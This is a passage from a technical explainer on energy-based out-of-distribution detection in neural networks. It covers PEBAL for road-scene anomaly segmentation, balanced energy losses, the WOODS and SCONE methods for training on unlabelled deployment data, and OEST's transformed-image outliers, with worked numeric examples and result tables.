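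The targets also change during training. If fine-tuning made all classes equally likely for each pixel, Z would be 1/3 and the target −4.33 for both. The dead zone would widen for the building-like pixel and narrow for the pole-like one.

### An energy for every pixel

Road scenes are the main application. A semantic segmentation network assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as road or building. Every pixel has its own logits and therefore its own energy, so a detector can outline a fallen rock instead of only flagging the whole image as unusual.

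Papers on road scenes usually follow OpenOOD's convention for FPR95, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged as outliers, called the false-alarm rate below.

Outliers usually fill a tiny part of the scene, so even at a low false-alarm rate, most of the flagged pixels can be false alarms. If an obstacle covers 2,000 of an image's two million pixels, a detector that flags 95% of the obstacle's pixels and 5% of the rest makes 1,900 correct detections and about 99,900 false alarms. Researchers therefore also report average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are outliers, and recall is the share of outlier pixels that are flagged.

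The two measures can look very different. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a false-alarm rate of 7.92% but an AP of only 10.45% for PEBAL, an energy-based detector, on a set of road obstacles.

### PEBAL, the earlier method

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, introduced PEBAL, which adapts the energy-bounded loss to pixels. They started from a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and fine-tuned it as follows:

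1. Cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled outlines, and paste them into Cityscapes scenes.
2. Apply the energy-bounded loss to every pixel, with m_in = −12 and m_out = −6.
3. Add an "anomaly" class that the network can choose instead of a known class, at a penalty equal to the square of the pixel's energy.
4. Discourage abrupt changes in energy between neighbouring pixels, and large energies of either sign.

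The penalty for choosing the extra "anomaly" class depends on the pixel's energy. It is 144 at an energy of −12 and 36 at −6, so the penalty is lower where the energy already suggests an outlier. At test time, PEBAL ignores the extra class and scores each pixel by the energy of the known classes, after some smoothing.

Pasting COCO objects into street scenes gives each training image both familiar and unfamiliar pixels. Tian and colleagues say that using whole COCO images, which contain almost only outlier pixels, makes training unstable and removes the street context. They fine-tuned only the last block of the network, and segmentation accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

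They tested each part on LostAndFound, which has 1,203 test images with small obstacles in front of a car:

| Training | AP | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, energy score | 66.37 | 15.69 |
| Energy-bounded loss alone | 70.24 | 8.92 |
| "Anomaly" class alone, fixed penalty | 72.73 | 3.81 |
| Both, with the energy-based penalty | 77.19 | 1.19 |
| Full PEBAL | 78.29 | 0.81 |

The energy-bounded loss was the weaker of PEBAL's two main parts, but combining them worked much better than using either alone. PEBAL did far worse on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 internet images with more varied objects, where its AP was 45.10% and its false-alarm rate was 44.58%. Replacing the WideResNet with a ResNet-101 improved these to 62.37% and 28.29%.

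### Balancing the loss on road scenes

Choi and colleagues replaced PEBAL's energy loss with the balanced version and kept the rest of the method. The main comparison uses the hidden test images of the Fishyscapes benchmark, which has a LostAndFound set with real obstacles and a Static set with objects digitally blended into street scenes. DenseHybrid, a competing method that also trains with outliers, combines a classifier with a generative model.

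| Method | LostAndFound, AP | LostAndFound, false-alarm rate | Static, AP | Static, false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 44.17 | 7.58 | 92.38 | 1.73 |
| DenseHybrid | 47.06 | 3.97 | 80.23 | 5.95 |
| PEBAL with the balanced loss | 51.83 | 3.76 | 94.62 | 0.99 |

The balanced loss roughly halved the false-alarm rate on real obstacles and raised AP by 7.66 points. On Static, where PEBAL was already strong, AP rose by only 2.24 points. An older detector with an extra network still had a higher AP on Static, at 96.76%, but reached only 31.31% on real obstacles. Choi and colleagues also used batches of 8 images instead of the 16 used by Tian and colleagues, so the loss was not the only difference between the two versions of PEBAL.

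### Classes with few training images

The other main application is long-tailed classification, where a few classes supply most of the training images. A classifier trained on such data is less confident about the rare classes, so a detector can mistake their images for outliers. The classifier also often assigns outliers to the common classes with high confidence. A loss that pushes equally on all outliers may therefore raise the energy of rare-class images for little benefit. The balanced loss pushes less on outliers that resemble rare classes.

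Choi and colleagues tested the balanced energy loss on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated each class's share of the outliers from 300,000 Tiny Images and fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 30,000 of them, with γ = 0.75. They report better detection than with Outlier Exposure or the energy-bounded loss.

In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation*, Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) later compared the three losses over six training runs and added a long-tailed version of ImageNet. FPR95 is again the share of outliers accepted.

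| Familiar set, long-tailed | Measure | Outlier Exposure | Energy-bounded loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 53.19 | 33.80 | 32.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 89.76 | 91.92 | 92.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 86.30 | 76.33 | 74.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 73.52 | 76.40 | 77.75 |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 90.98 | 76.89 | 76.98 |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 68.33 | 69.43 | 71.16 |

Balancing helped much less here than on road scenes. It improved FPR95 by 0.97 and 1.47 points on the CIFAR sets, less than twice the variation between runs, and made no real difference to FPR95 on ImageNet. Switching from Outlier Exposure to the energy-bounded loss had a far larger effect than balancing did.

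Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed more, at 81.37% with the balanced loss and 74.57% with the energy-bounded loss. But Miao and colleagues follow Choi and colleagues in correcting the logits for class frequency when they measure accuracy. If the energy-bounded figure lacks that correction, the correction may account for much of the difference.

Miao and colleagues object that the balanced loss still needs hand-tuned margins. Their alternative divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of that class's exponentials over the training batch. This puts all classes on the same scale, so the margins can be fixed. The improvement over the balanced loss was again small, with an FPR95 of 74.44% on CIFAR-100.

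Correcting the score during testing helped more. The detector keeps a running average of the exponentials of the logits for test images it has flagged as outliers, then reduces the contribution of classes where that average is high. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 of the network trained with the balanced loss from 74.86% to 70.51% without retraining.

### Ordinary classification, where little is left to balance

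Choi and colleagues also report improvements over both older losses on the ordinary CIFAR sets, where every class has the same number of training images. However, the settings they use there almost eliminate the balancing. With γ = 0.025, a class that attracts 40 times as many outliers as another has a P_γ only about 10% higher, since 40^0.025 ≈ 1.10.

Z is then close to 1/K for every outlier. The target is about −4 on both CIFAR-10 (α = 10) and CIFAR-100 (α = 100), while the weight is about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The balanced loss is therefore nearly the same as the original with m_out raised from −5 to −4 and the outlier term made 10 or 100 times weaker.

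Any improvement on these sets probably comes from those two changes rather than from treating outliers differently from one another. The long-tailed experiments include the same changes, and Z is also well below 1 for most outliers there. Comparing the balanced loss with a version that sets γ to 0 would isolate the effect of balancing, because both have the extra margin and the weaker outlier term.

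### Combining pixel energy with feature geometry

More recent work on road scenes often keeps the training unchanged and adds information that the logits lack. The geometric part of *Energy-Aware NECO* is a ratio measuring how much of a pixel's feature vector lies along the main directions of variation in familiar data. If the vector has length 5 after subtracting the average feature vector of familiar data, and the part along those directions has length 4, the ratio is 0.8. A low ratio suggests an outlier.

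Energy alone had an AUROC of 81.71% and the geometric ratio alone 82.80%. A weighted average of the two standardised scores reached 85.39%. This average beat an ensemble of networks (81.24%), but the ensemble was better when the detector had to catch nearly every outlier pixel, which matters for driving. The test used a small set of images chosen to limit extreme weather and lighting, so the improvement may not hold in harder conditions.

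*SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) combines energy with a different geometric measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point in feature space. If doubling the distance quadruples the number of neighbours, the dimension is 2. Outliers tend to have higher dimensionality than inliers.

SupLID averages the energy over small patches of similar pixels and multiplies the average by a score derived from this dimension. In an example with PEBAL, the geometric measure detected parts of an object that energy had missed and gave lower scores to some false alarms, but it did not cover whole objects by itself. Udayangani and colleagues report that the combination improves several existing scores without retraining the network.

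According to *OoDDINO* (2025), a single threshold can cause false alarms in the background and still miss parts of an object, because anomaly scores vary across an image. Its method first locates likely objects, then sets separate thresholds for those regions and the background.

Energy does worse on the three-dimensional point clouds that cars record with laser scanners (LiDAR). *DriveOSS* (2026) tested plain energy scores on five networks, two of which also used camera images, and measured AUROCs from 46.53% to 72.27%. LIDO, a method designed for LiDAR, reached 92.97%.

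Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point to another imbalance, in which a single scan can contain millions of familiar points and only a handful of outliers. Fixed energy margins are hard to calibrate on such data, so their loss uses no margins and has a single weight to make the rare outlier points count for more. It trains on the difference between the energy of the known-class outputs and the energy of an equal number of extra outputs for outliers. They report an FPR95 36% lower than the strongest earlier method's.

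## Training on unlabelled deployment data: WOODS and SCONE

Every training method described so far needs images known to be outliers. Clean collections of outliers are scarce because web images often include the familiar classes, as the near-duplicates in Tiny Images showed. A collection may also look nothing like the outliers a detector encounters in use. A deployed classifier, however, receives a steady supply of unlabelled images that includes the outliers it should detect. But most of these images belong to familiar classes, and nobody has marked the outliers.

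Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed a method called WOODS for training on such "wild" data. They describe it as a mixture,

P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

where π is the share of outliers. With π = 0.1, nine images in ten are familiar.

### Pushing up the whole mixture

The simplest approach is to treat the whole mixture as auxiliary outliers. Suppose we do this using the energy-bounded loss, with margins of −23 for labelled images and −5 for the mixture, and equal numbers of each in every batch. If π = 0.1, a clearly familiar image is 0.9 times as likely to appear in the mixture as in the labelled data. Its chance of coming from the labelled half is therefore 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%, and the energy that minimises its expected loss rises from −23 to −14.5.

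In theory this doesn't harm the ranking, because images that are more likely to be outliers still have higher best energies, but the differences between those energies shrink. An image equally typical of both distributions has a best energy of −14 whether or not the outliers are clean. That is nine units above a clearly familiar image when the outliers are clean, but only half a unit above it with the mixture, and small training errors can easily erase so small a gap.

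### Limits in place of a fixed weight

WOODS looks for the network that accepts the fewest unlabelled images while staying within two limits:

- at most a share α of the labelled images may have an energy above zero, which counts as a rejection;
- the average classification loss may not exceed τ.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 5% and τ to twice the loss of the classifier they started from. Without the limit α, the best solution would be to reject every input.

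The mixture can stand in for clean outliers because of a simple identity:

share of mixture accepted = π · (share of outliers accepted) + (1 − π) · (1 − share of familiar images rejected)

Suppose a set of 1,000 unlabelled images contains 900 familiar images and 100 outliers. A detector that rejects 5% of the familiar images accepts the other 855. If it also accepts 40 outliers, it accepts 895 images in total. If it accepts only 10 outliers, the total is 865. As long as the number of accepted familiar images stays at 855, the only way to lower the total is to reject more outliers.

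The method therefore doesn't require labels showing which images are outliers, or even the value of π. But a low π magnifies errors. An error of one percentage point in the estimated share of the mixture accepted becomes an error of ten points in the implied share of outliers accepted at π = 0.1, and twenty points at π = 0.05. The paper's formal guarantee has the same 1/π factor. The guarantee also depends on limiting how flexible the network is. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks can fit even random labels, and rely on weight decay, a low learning rate and the classification task to restrain the network.

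### A sigmoid in place of the hinge

Counting accepted images gives no gradient, so WOODS replaces each count with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. The loss is 1/(1 + exp(w·E)) for an unlabelled image and 1/(1 + exp(−w·E)) for a labelled one. The slope w is positive and learned in training. (The paper prints the signs the other way round, which works only for a negative w.)

If the unlabelled mixture contains the familiar CIFAR-10 image and the house number from earlier, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11, the squared hinge and the sigmoid treat them very differently. With m_out = −5, the hinge pushes up the CIFAR-10 image's energy about three times as hard as the house number's, because the CIFAR-10 image lies further below the margin. With w = 1, the sigmoid pushes up the house number's energy about 59 times as hard as the CIFAR-10 image's, because its force is strongest at zero energy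 and fades on both sides.

In a mixture, the images with the lowest energies are mostly familiar, so it helps to push them least. But at w = 1 both forces are tiny, about 0.0008 and 0.00001, so an outlier that starts with a very low energy may stay there. A smaller w spreads the force more widely, giving 0.022 and 0.019 at w = 0.1.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

Liu and colleagues gave their energy terms a fixed weight of 0.1. WOODS adjusts the weight of each limit during training with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Let u be the amount by which an average loss exceeds its limit. The method adds this penalty to the training loss:

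λu + (β/2)u², as long as λ + βu is positive, and a constant otherwise

The slope, λ + βu, acts as the limit's current weight. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and an average loss of 0.15 against a limit of 0.05, u is 0.10 and the weight is 0.60. Once λ + βu reaches zero, the penalty is flat and exerts no force, as in a dead zone. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start from an ordinary trained classifier.
2. Draw 128 labelled and 128 unlabelled images. Add the sigmoid loss of the unlabelled images to the two penalties, and take a gradient step.
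3. At the end of each epoch, raise λ for a limit that the network exceeds, in proportion to the excess, and lower it for a limit with room to spare. With a step size of 1, an excess of 0.10 raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6.
4. If the excess is more than 0.05, also multiply β by 1.1 or 1.5.
5. Repeat for 50 or 100 epochs.

So the pressure keeps growing until the network meets the limit. Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that the network meets it to within the tolerance of 0.05. That tolerance is as large as the 5% limit, so the average loss on labelled images could be as high as 0.10.

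### How well WOODS detects outliers

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used half of the CIFAR training images as labelled data and put the other half, without labels, in the mixture. They fine-tuned a WideResNet and repeated each experiment five times. In the main test, the outliers in the mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers. The table gives averages over SVHN, Textures, Places365 and two LSUN sets, with π = 0.1.

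| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy without fine-tuning | 32.87 | 94.84 | 72.12 | 75.96 |
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 7.38 | 94.07 | 18.89 | 71.65 |
| Energy-bounded loss on the mixture | 8.52 | 94.81 | 19.72 | 73.46 |
| WOODS | 3.77 | 94.84 | 11.53 | 74.79 |
| WOODS with a separate detection output | 2.76 | 94.71 | 7.80 | 75.22 |

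WOODS did better than both older losses, although they also worked fairly well when 90% of the mixture was in-distribution data. The version in the last row replaces energy with an outlier score that a small extra network learns from the classifier's features. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect this version to do worse on kinds of outlier it wasn't trained on, because energy is a reasonable score even before any outlier training.

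They tested that harder case by taking the mixture's outliers from 300,000 Tiny Images. The next table shows the average FPR95 on the same five test sets, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set.

| Share of outliers in the mixture | Outlier Exposure | Energy-bounded loss | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.37 | 64.89 | 59.12 |
| 10% | 73.62 | 62.70 | 54.31 |
| 20% | 64.70 | 57.47 | 50.79 |
| 50% | 53.14 | 51.77 | 47.87 |
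| 100% | 44.95 | 46.88 | 46.58 |

WOODS has no advantage when the outlier data is clean, but its performance drops less as in-distribution images are mixed in. The kind of outlier matters even more. When outliers made up 10% of the unlabelled data, WOODS had an FPR95 of 11.53% if they matched the test outliers and 54.31% if they came from Tiny Images. Most of the benefit of deployment data therefore depends on future outliers resembling past ones.

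Two features of these experiments make the task easier than real deployment. The program drew the outliers for every batch from the same fixed pool, so a low π meant fewer outliers per batch but not fewer distinct outliers to learn from. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tuned their settings on images they knew to be outliers. Their appendix describes how to tune on the mixture alone, by choosing the network that accepts the fewest unlabelled images while still accepting 95% of the labelled ones.

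### Familiar objects in changed conditions

The identity behind WOODS assumes that the familiar images in the mixture look like the labelled ones. But a car classifier trained on images taken in sunshine will also receive images of cars in snow. This is called covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) showed that WOODS confuses such images with new classes, and proposed a modified method called SCONE.

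The limit on false alarms covers only images like the labelled ones. Rejecting a snowy car doesn't violate that limit, and it lowers the share of the mixture that the detector accepts. The boundary therefore moves as close to the labelled data as the limit allows, leaving the snowy cars outside. Raising their energy also evens out their class probabilities, which leads to classification errors.

In the main experiment, Bai and colleagues used a mixture of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, and 10% outliers. The next table shows the results with SVHN as the outliers. Accuracy on noisy images is the share whose top predicted class is correct, including images the detector would reject.

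| Method | Accuracy, noisy images | Accuracy, ordinary images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with energy score | 75.05 | 94.84 | 35.59 |
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 37.61 | 94.68 | 0.84 |
| Energy-bounded loss on the mixture | 20.74 | 90.22 | 0.86 |
| WOODS | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| SCONE | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |

The energy-bounded loss has an excellent FPR95, but its accuracy on noisy images is only about twice the 10% expected from guessing. WOODS lowers this accuracy less, but still by 22 points compared with the ordinary classifier.

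### How a margin moves the boundary

SCONE differs from WOODS only in requiring that at most 5% of the labelled images have an energy above a negative margin η, rather than above zero. Both methods keep the boundary for rejecting an image at zero, so WOODS is SCONE with η = 0.

Bai and colleagues explain the effect with a drawing of two classes, which a few invented numbers can reproduce. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, t is an image's distance from the labelled cats, and WOODS produces a cat logit of 1 − t and a dog logit of −1. A margin of η = −5 forces the network to lower the energy of the labelled cats, and it does this by raising the cat logit to 5 − t.

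| Image | t | Logits without margin | Energy | Logits with margin | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 0 | 1, −1 | −1.13 | 5, −1 | −5.00 |
| Noisy cat | 2 | −1, −1 | 0.31 | 3, −1 | −3.02 |
| Outlier | 8 | −7, −1 | 1.00 | −3, −1 | 0.87 |

Without the margin, energy reaches zero at t = 1.46, so the detector rejects the noisy cat, and the classifier can't tell it from a dog. With the margin, this boundary moves out to t = 5.46. The detector then accepts the noisy cat, the classifier clearly predicts cat, and the outlier is still beyond the boundary.

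The example works only because the cat logit falls at the same rate in both cases. If the network met the margin with a cat logit of 5 − 3t, the noisy cat would again have logits of −1 and −1. Bai and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how fast the logits can change. Let f be the difference between the two logits, L the most that f can change per unit of distance, and δ the largest distance from a noisy image to a labelled image of the same class. If every labelled image meets both the margin and its correct label, the classifier gets every noisy image right whenever

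η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

The proof sets the two logits to f/2 and −f/2. An energy below −5 then requires f to have an absolute value of at least 8.61. With L = 3 and δ = 2, moving to the noisy image changes f by at most 6, so f keeps its sign.

This argument has a gap, because a network can also lower its energy by doubling all its logits. That doubles L as well, so it brings the noisy images no closer to safety. Something else, such as weight decay, has to limit L. The result also includes the claim that the detector accepts every noisy image, but this is true of any image in the simplified model. The model's logits are f/2 and −f/2, so the energy can never rise above −0.69 and no image can cross a boundary at zero.

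### Sensitivity to the margin

Bai and colleagues tried eight margins on the mixture with SVHN. The table shows six of them, along with the share of unlabelled images that the detector rejected.

| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 | Share of mixture rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
| −1 | 55.55 | 2.56 | 57.53 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
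| −20 | 84.57 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

Small margins hardly help, and large ones worsen detection without improving accuracy further. Almost all of the change happens between −2 and −10, where no values were tested, so a better compromise may lie in that range.

Bai and colleagues use the last column to choose the margin without labels, picking the value at which the share of rejected inputs drops. Without a margin, the detector rejected 58.49% of the mixture, nearly all of the 60% that was noisy or an outlier. At a margin of −10, it rejected 17.30%. If that 17.30% includes all the outliers, the detector still rejects about 8% of the familiar images, clean and noisy combined.

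As the share of noisy images in the mixture rose from 0% to 90%, accuracy on noisy test images fell from 76.44% to 52.84% for WOODS but rose from 76.52% to 86.18% for SCONE. WOODS gets worse because it raises the energy of more noisy images, but it is less clear why SCONE improves. The noisy images have no labels, the loss pushes their energy up, and the proof does not depend on how many there are. One possible reason is batch normalisation, a part of the WideResNet that rescales its internal signals using averages over the training images. More noisy images in training would adapt those averages to noise.

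In a test of 19 kinds of image damage, SCONE helped most where WOODS did worst. On images blurred as if by frosted glass, accuracy rose from 38.22% with WOODS to 69.32% with SCONE. For seven kinds, accuracy rose by less than 0.6 points, and FPR95 sometimes rose sharply. With defocus blur, for example, accuracy went from 94.76% to 94.86% while FPR95 rose from 0.88% to 11.19%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with Gaussian noise, accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.46% to 65.34%, but FPR95 also rose, from 10.50% to 27.13%.

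### Linking similar images

A later method avoids this trade-off partly by leaving energy out of its training objective. Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, use the same three-part mixture but treat the images as points in a graph. Two images are linked if they are altered versions of the same image, such as crops, or labelled images of the same class. Training pulls the features of linked images together and pushes other pairs apart. The detector scores an image by its distance to the nearest familiar images in feature space.

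Their theory predicts when this should work. In one example, the inputs are sketches and paintings of angels and tigers, and the outliers are pictures of pandas. Only the sketches have labels. The network can keep three features, which correspond to the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths. Two of them separate the pandas from everything else. The third separates either angels from tigers or sketches from paintings, whichever distinction has the larger eigenvalue.

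Let α be the strength of links between images of the same class in different styles, and β the strength of links between images of different classes in the same style, both relative to links between images of the same class and style. The eigenvalues are roughly 1 − 4β for class and 1 − 4.5α for style. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.08, they are 0.68 and 0.55, so the third feature captures class and the classifier also works on paintings. If β exceeds 9/8 of α, the third feature captures style instead, and the network can't distinguish angels from tigers.

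| Outliers | SCONE: accuracy, noisy images | SCONE: FPR95 | Graph method: accuracy, noisy images | Graph method: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.69 | 10.86 | 86.62 | 0.13 |
| LSUN-Crop | 84.58 | 10.23 | 85.88 | 1.76 |
| Textures | 85.56 | 37.15 | 81.40 | 12.05 |

The graph method detects outliers much better on all three sets, but it is less accurate on noisy images with Textures and on ordinary images with all three sets (93.10% against 94.65% with SVHN, for example). Wang and Li also trained for 1,000 epochs, ten times as many as SCONE, and changed both the loss and the score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the graph.

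### Sorting the mixture by energy

WOODS and SCONE never decide whether a particular unlabelled image is an outlier. PSA, a method from December 2025, does. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use energy to sort the images into three groups:

1. Train on labelled images alone for 30 epochs and record their energies.
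2. Treat an unlabelled image as familiar if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled images, and give it the label of its top class.
3. Treat it as an outlier if its energy is higher than that of 70% of the labelled images (90% when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set).
4. Ignore the images in between for now.
5. Train with cross-entropy on the familiar images and Outlier Exposure on the outliers, and sort again at each epoch with the same two thresholds.
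6. After 200 epochs, train again on the final groups.

A further loss term pulls images of the same class together in feature space and treats all outliers as one class.

Peng and colleagues took their unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the CIFAR classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and softmax confidence as the score, the average FPR95 was 13.06% for PSA and 22.79% for ET-OOD, an earlier method that must label every image as either familiar or an outlier. With energy as the score, the gap was much smaller, at 10.79% against 12.86%. Without the group of ignored images, PSA's softmax FPR95 rose from 13.06% to 20.49%.

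### When the first energies are wrong

Sorting errors can reinforce themselves. If an outlier starts with a low energy, PSA labels it as a familiar class and trains on that label, which lowers the outlier's energy further. If a familiar image starts with a high energy, the outlier loss trains the network to make less confident predictions for it.

PSA reduces the first kind of error much more than the second. By the end of training, 80% of the images it labelled familiar were familiar, compared with 14% for ET-OOD. Of the images it labelled outliers, 92.9% were outliers, only slightly more than their roughly 89% share of the collection. PSA correctly identified 1,897 familiar images but trained on about 6,400 others as outliers.

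Such errors can make retraining harmful. On CIFAR-10, a second round of training on the final groups improved PSA's FPR95 from 19.00% to 13.06%, but worsened ET-OOD's from 22.79% to 24.94%. It also worsened the FPR95 of UDG, another method that sorts every image, from 36.22% to 44.39%. The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-100, where UDG improved slightly.

With poorly chosen thresholds, using the unlabelled data can be worse than leaving it out. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had an FPR95 of 46.03%. When Peng and colleagues lowered the threshold for familiar images from 90% to 60%, many more outliers received familiar labels, and FPR95 rose to 85.33% and 87.35% with two different outlier thresholds. At 90%, several outlier thresholds gave an FPR95 between 13% and 16%.

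WOODS has no such groups, but the initial energies still matter because the sigmoid barely changes the energy of an outlier that starts very low. Near outliers are the most likely to start that low. Neither Katz-Samuels and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested a network trained on one CIFAR dataset with the other as the outliers. On that test, the energy-bounded loss did worse than no outlier training.

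## Training on energy differences instead of fixed levels

Most of the objectives described so far compare an image's energy with a fixed level, such as a margin of −23 or the boundary at zero in WOODS. Wu and colleagues argue that a fixed level has no stable meaning while the network is changing, so they train on the difference between two energies. Their method also makes its own outliers from the training images, so it doesn't need a separate collection of them.

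### The moving normaliser

The objection is that lowering E(x) need not raise the density p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The normalizer Z depends on the energy of every possible input, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that it changes with every update of the weights.

Suppose only two images exist, with energies of −5 and −3. Then Z is e⁵ + e³ = 168.5, and the first image has a probability of 88%. If a training step lowers the energies to −6 and −5, Z rises to 551.8, and the first image's probability falls to 73% even though its energy is lower.

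A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues had already raised this point. Wu and colleagues added a measurement by tracking Z while fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier, and saw it fluctuate widely. Since nobody can compute the real Z, they summed exp(−E(x)) over the images in the OpenOOD benchmark. The lowest energies dominate this sum, and fine-tuning deliberately lowers the energies of familiar images. If one image's energy falls from −11 to −25, its term grows by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Large changes in the sum are therefore expected, and are weak evidence about Z itself, which is an integral over all possible inputs.

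A detector only needs to rank inputs by their energies under one trained network, and the normalizing constant Z doesn't change that ranking. The energy-bounded loss doesn't depend on Z either, because the energy that minimizes it for a given image depends only on the probability that the image is ID rather than an outlier. The objection shows that fine-tuning with this loss doesn't fit a density to the data, but it doesn't show that the resulting detector is worse.

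### Transformed images as outliers

The method, OEST (Outlier Exposure by Simple Transformations), first appeared in *OEST* (2023). It is meant for fields such as medical imaging, where suitable outliers are scarce. Unsuitable outliers may hardly help. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten Japanese characters and tested it on handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 89.6% without outlier training, 91.4% with CIFAR-10 photographs as auxiliary outliers and 99.8% with handwritten letters. Using transformed copies of the training images as outliers gave 98.6% with no outside data.

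For CIFAR-10, OEST fine-tunes a trained classifier for ten epochs:

1. Draw a batch of training images and apply cross-entropy to them as usual.
2. Draw a second batch and transform its images by rotating them, blurring them, shuffling their patches, cutting out a region, adding noise or reducing them to edges.
3. Lower the energies of the first batch and raise those of the second.

For CIFAR-100, the researchers added a seventh, more varied transformation and used two transformed images for each ordinary one.

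Some transformations work much better than others. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the average FPR95 over six sets of outliers was 48.24% before fine-tuning. It fell to 17.81% with rotation alone, 18.25% with shuffled patches, 23.29% with cut-outs, 25.09% with blur and 33.85% with edges. Noise alone lowered it only to 46.38%, and all six together lowered it to 15.33%. The paper prints other averages for rotation and shuffled patches, but they don't match its results for the individual test sets. As before, these FPR95 figures probably follow OpenOOD's convention. Rotation and shuffled patches, the two best single transformations, leave colours and textures largely intact but disturb the layout of the object.

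The drawback of this choice of outliers is that OEST trains the network to give a blurred photograph of a dog a high energy, although OpenOOD doesn't count such an image as an outlier and SCONE is designed to keep it on the familiar side. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but they don't report how often the detector rejects familiar objects in poor conditions.

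### A logistic loss on the difference

The first version of OEST used the energy-bounded loss, with margins of −25 and −7. A later version, OEST*, replaces it with what Wu and colleagues call the energy-barrier loss. They print it as log σ(d/β), where σ is the sigmoid function, β is a scale and d is the energy of a transformed image minus that of an ordinary one. Minimising this expression would shrink the gap and then reverse it, so a minus sign must be missing. The intended loss is

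L = −log σ(d/β) = log(1 + exp(−d/β))

Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, the two log Z terms cancel and the difference d equals log p(x_in) − log p(x_per), where x_in is the ordinary image and x_per is the transformed one.

The CIFAR-10 image and the house number from earlier, with energies of −11.19 and −7.11, can stand in for such a pair. Their gap is 4.08, so with β = 1 the loss is log(1 + e^(−4.08)), or about 0.017. If the energies were swapped, the loss would be 4.10. With the printed sign, these values would be −0.017 and −4.10, so minimizing the loss would push the energies toward the wrong order.

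The loss approaches zero as the gap widens but never reaches it, so it has no dead zone. How much force remains depends on the scale:

| Gap | Force on each energy, β = 1 | Force on each energy, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4.08 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| 18 | 0.000000015 | 0.014 |

With β = 1, the force at a gap of 18 is almost zero, so the pair is effectively in a dead zone. Wu and colleagues used β = 10. They found that AUROC generally rose as β increased from 0.05 to 10, perhaps because a larger β keeps more pairs active.

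The loss depends on the difference between energies, not their absolute values, like the single-margin hinge loss that Liu and colleagues rejected in 2020. Energies of 88.81 and 92.89 give the same loss as −11.19 and −7.11, so the threshold has to be set after training.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that only relative energies matter to a normalised density, so a loss on differences is a natural choice. Wu and colleagues also present their loss as true to the spirit of maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a density, but cancelling Z is not enough to make it so. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) shows that maximum likelihood lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the model itself. OEST* instead raises the energy of transformed images, even when the model already assigns them low probability. A wider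 gap makes the ordinary image more probable relative to the transformed one, but both can still become less probable if the energy of some third image falls further.

The best possible energies also suggest that Z is not the important difference between the two losses. Let p be the probability that an image is an ordinary training image and not a transformed one, in an equal mixture of the two. The expected difference loss is lowest when

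E(x) = c − β · log(p/(1 − p))

where c is any constant. Energy falls as p rises, so the ideal ranking is the same as for the energy-bounded loss. The spacing is very different, though. With β = 10, images with p = 0.99 and p = 0.999 are 23 units apart. With hinge margins of −25 and −7, they are only 0.16 apart, and small training errors could easily reverse their order. If the difference loss works better, the reason must lie in such practical effects.

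### The energy-barrier theorem

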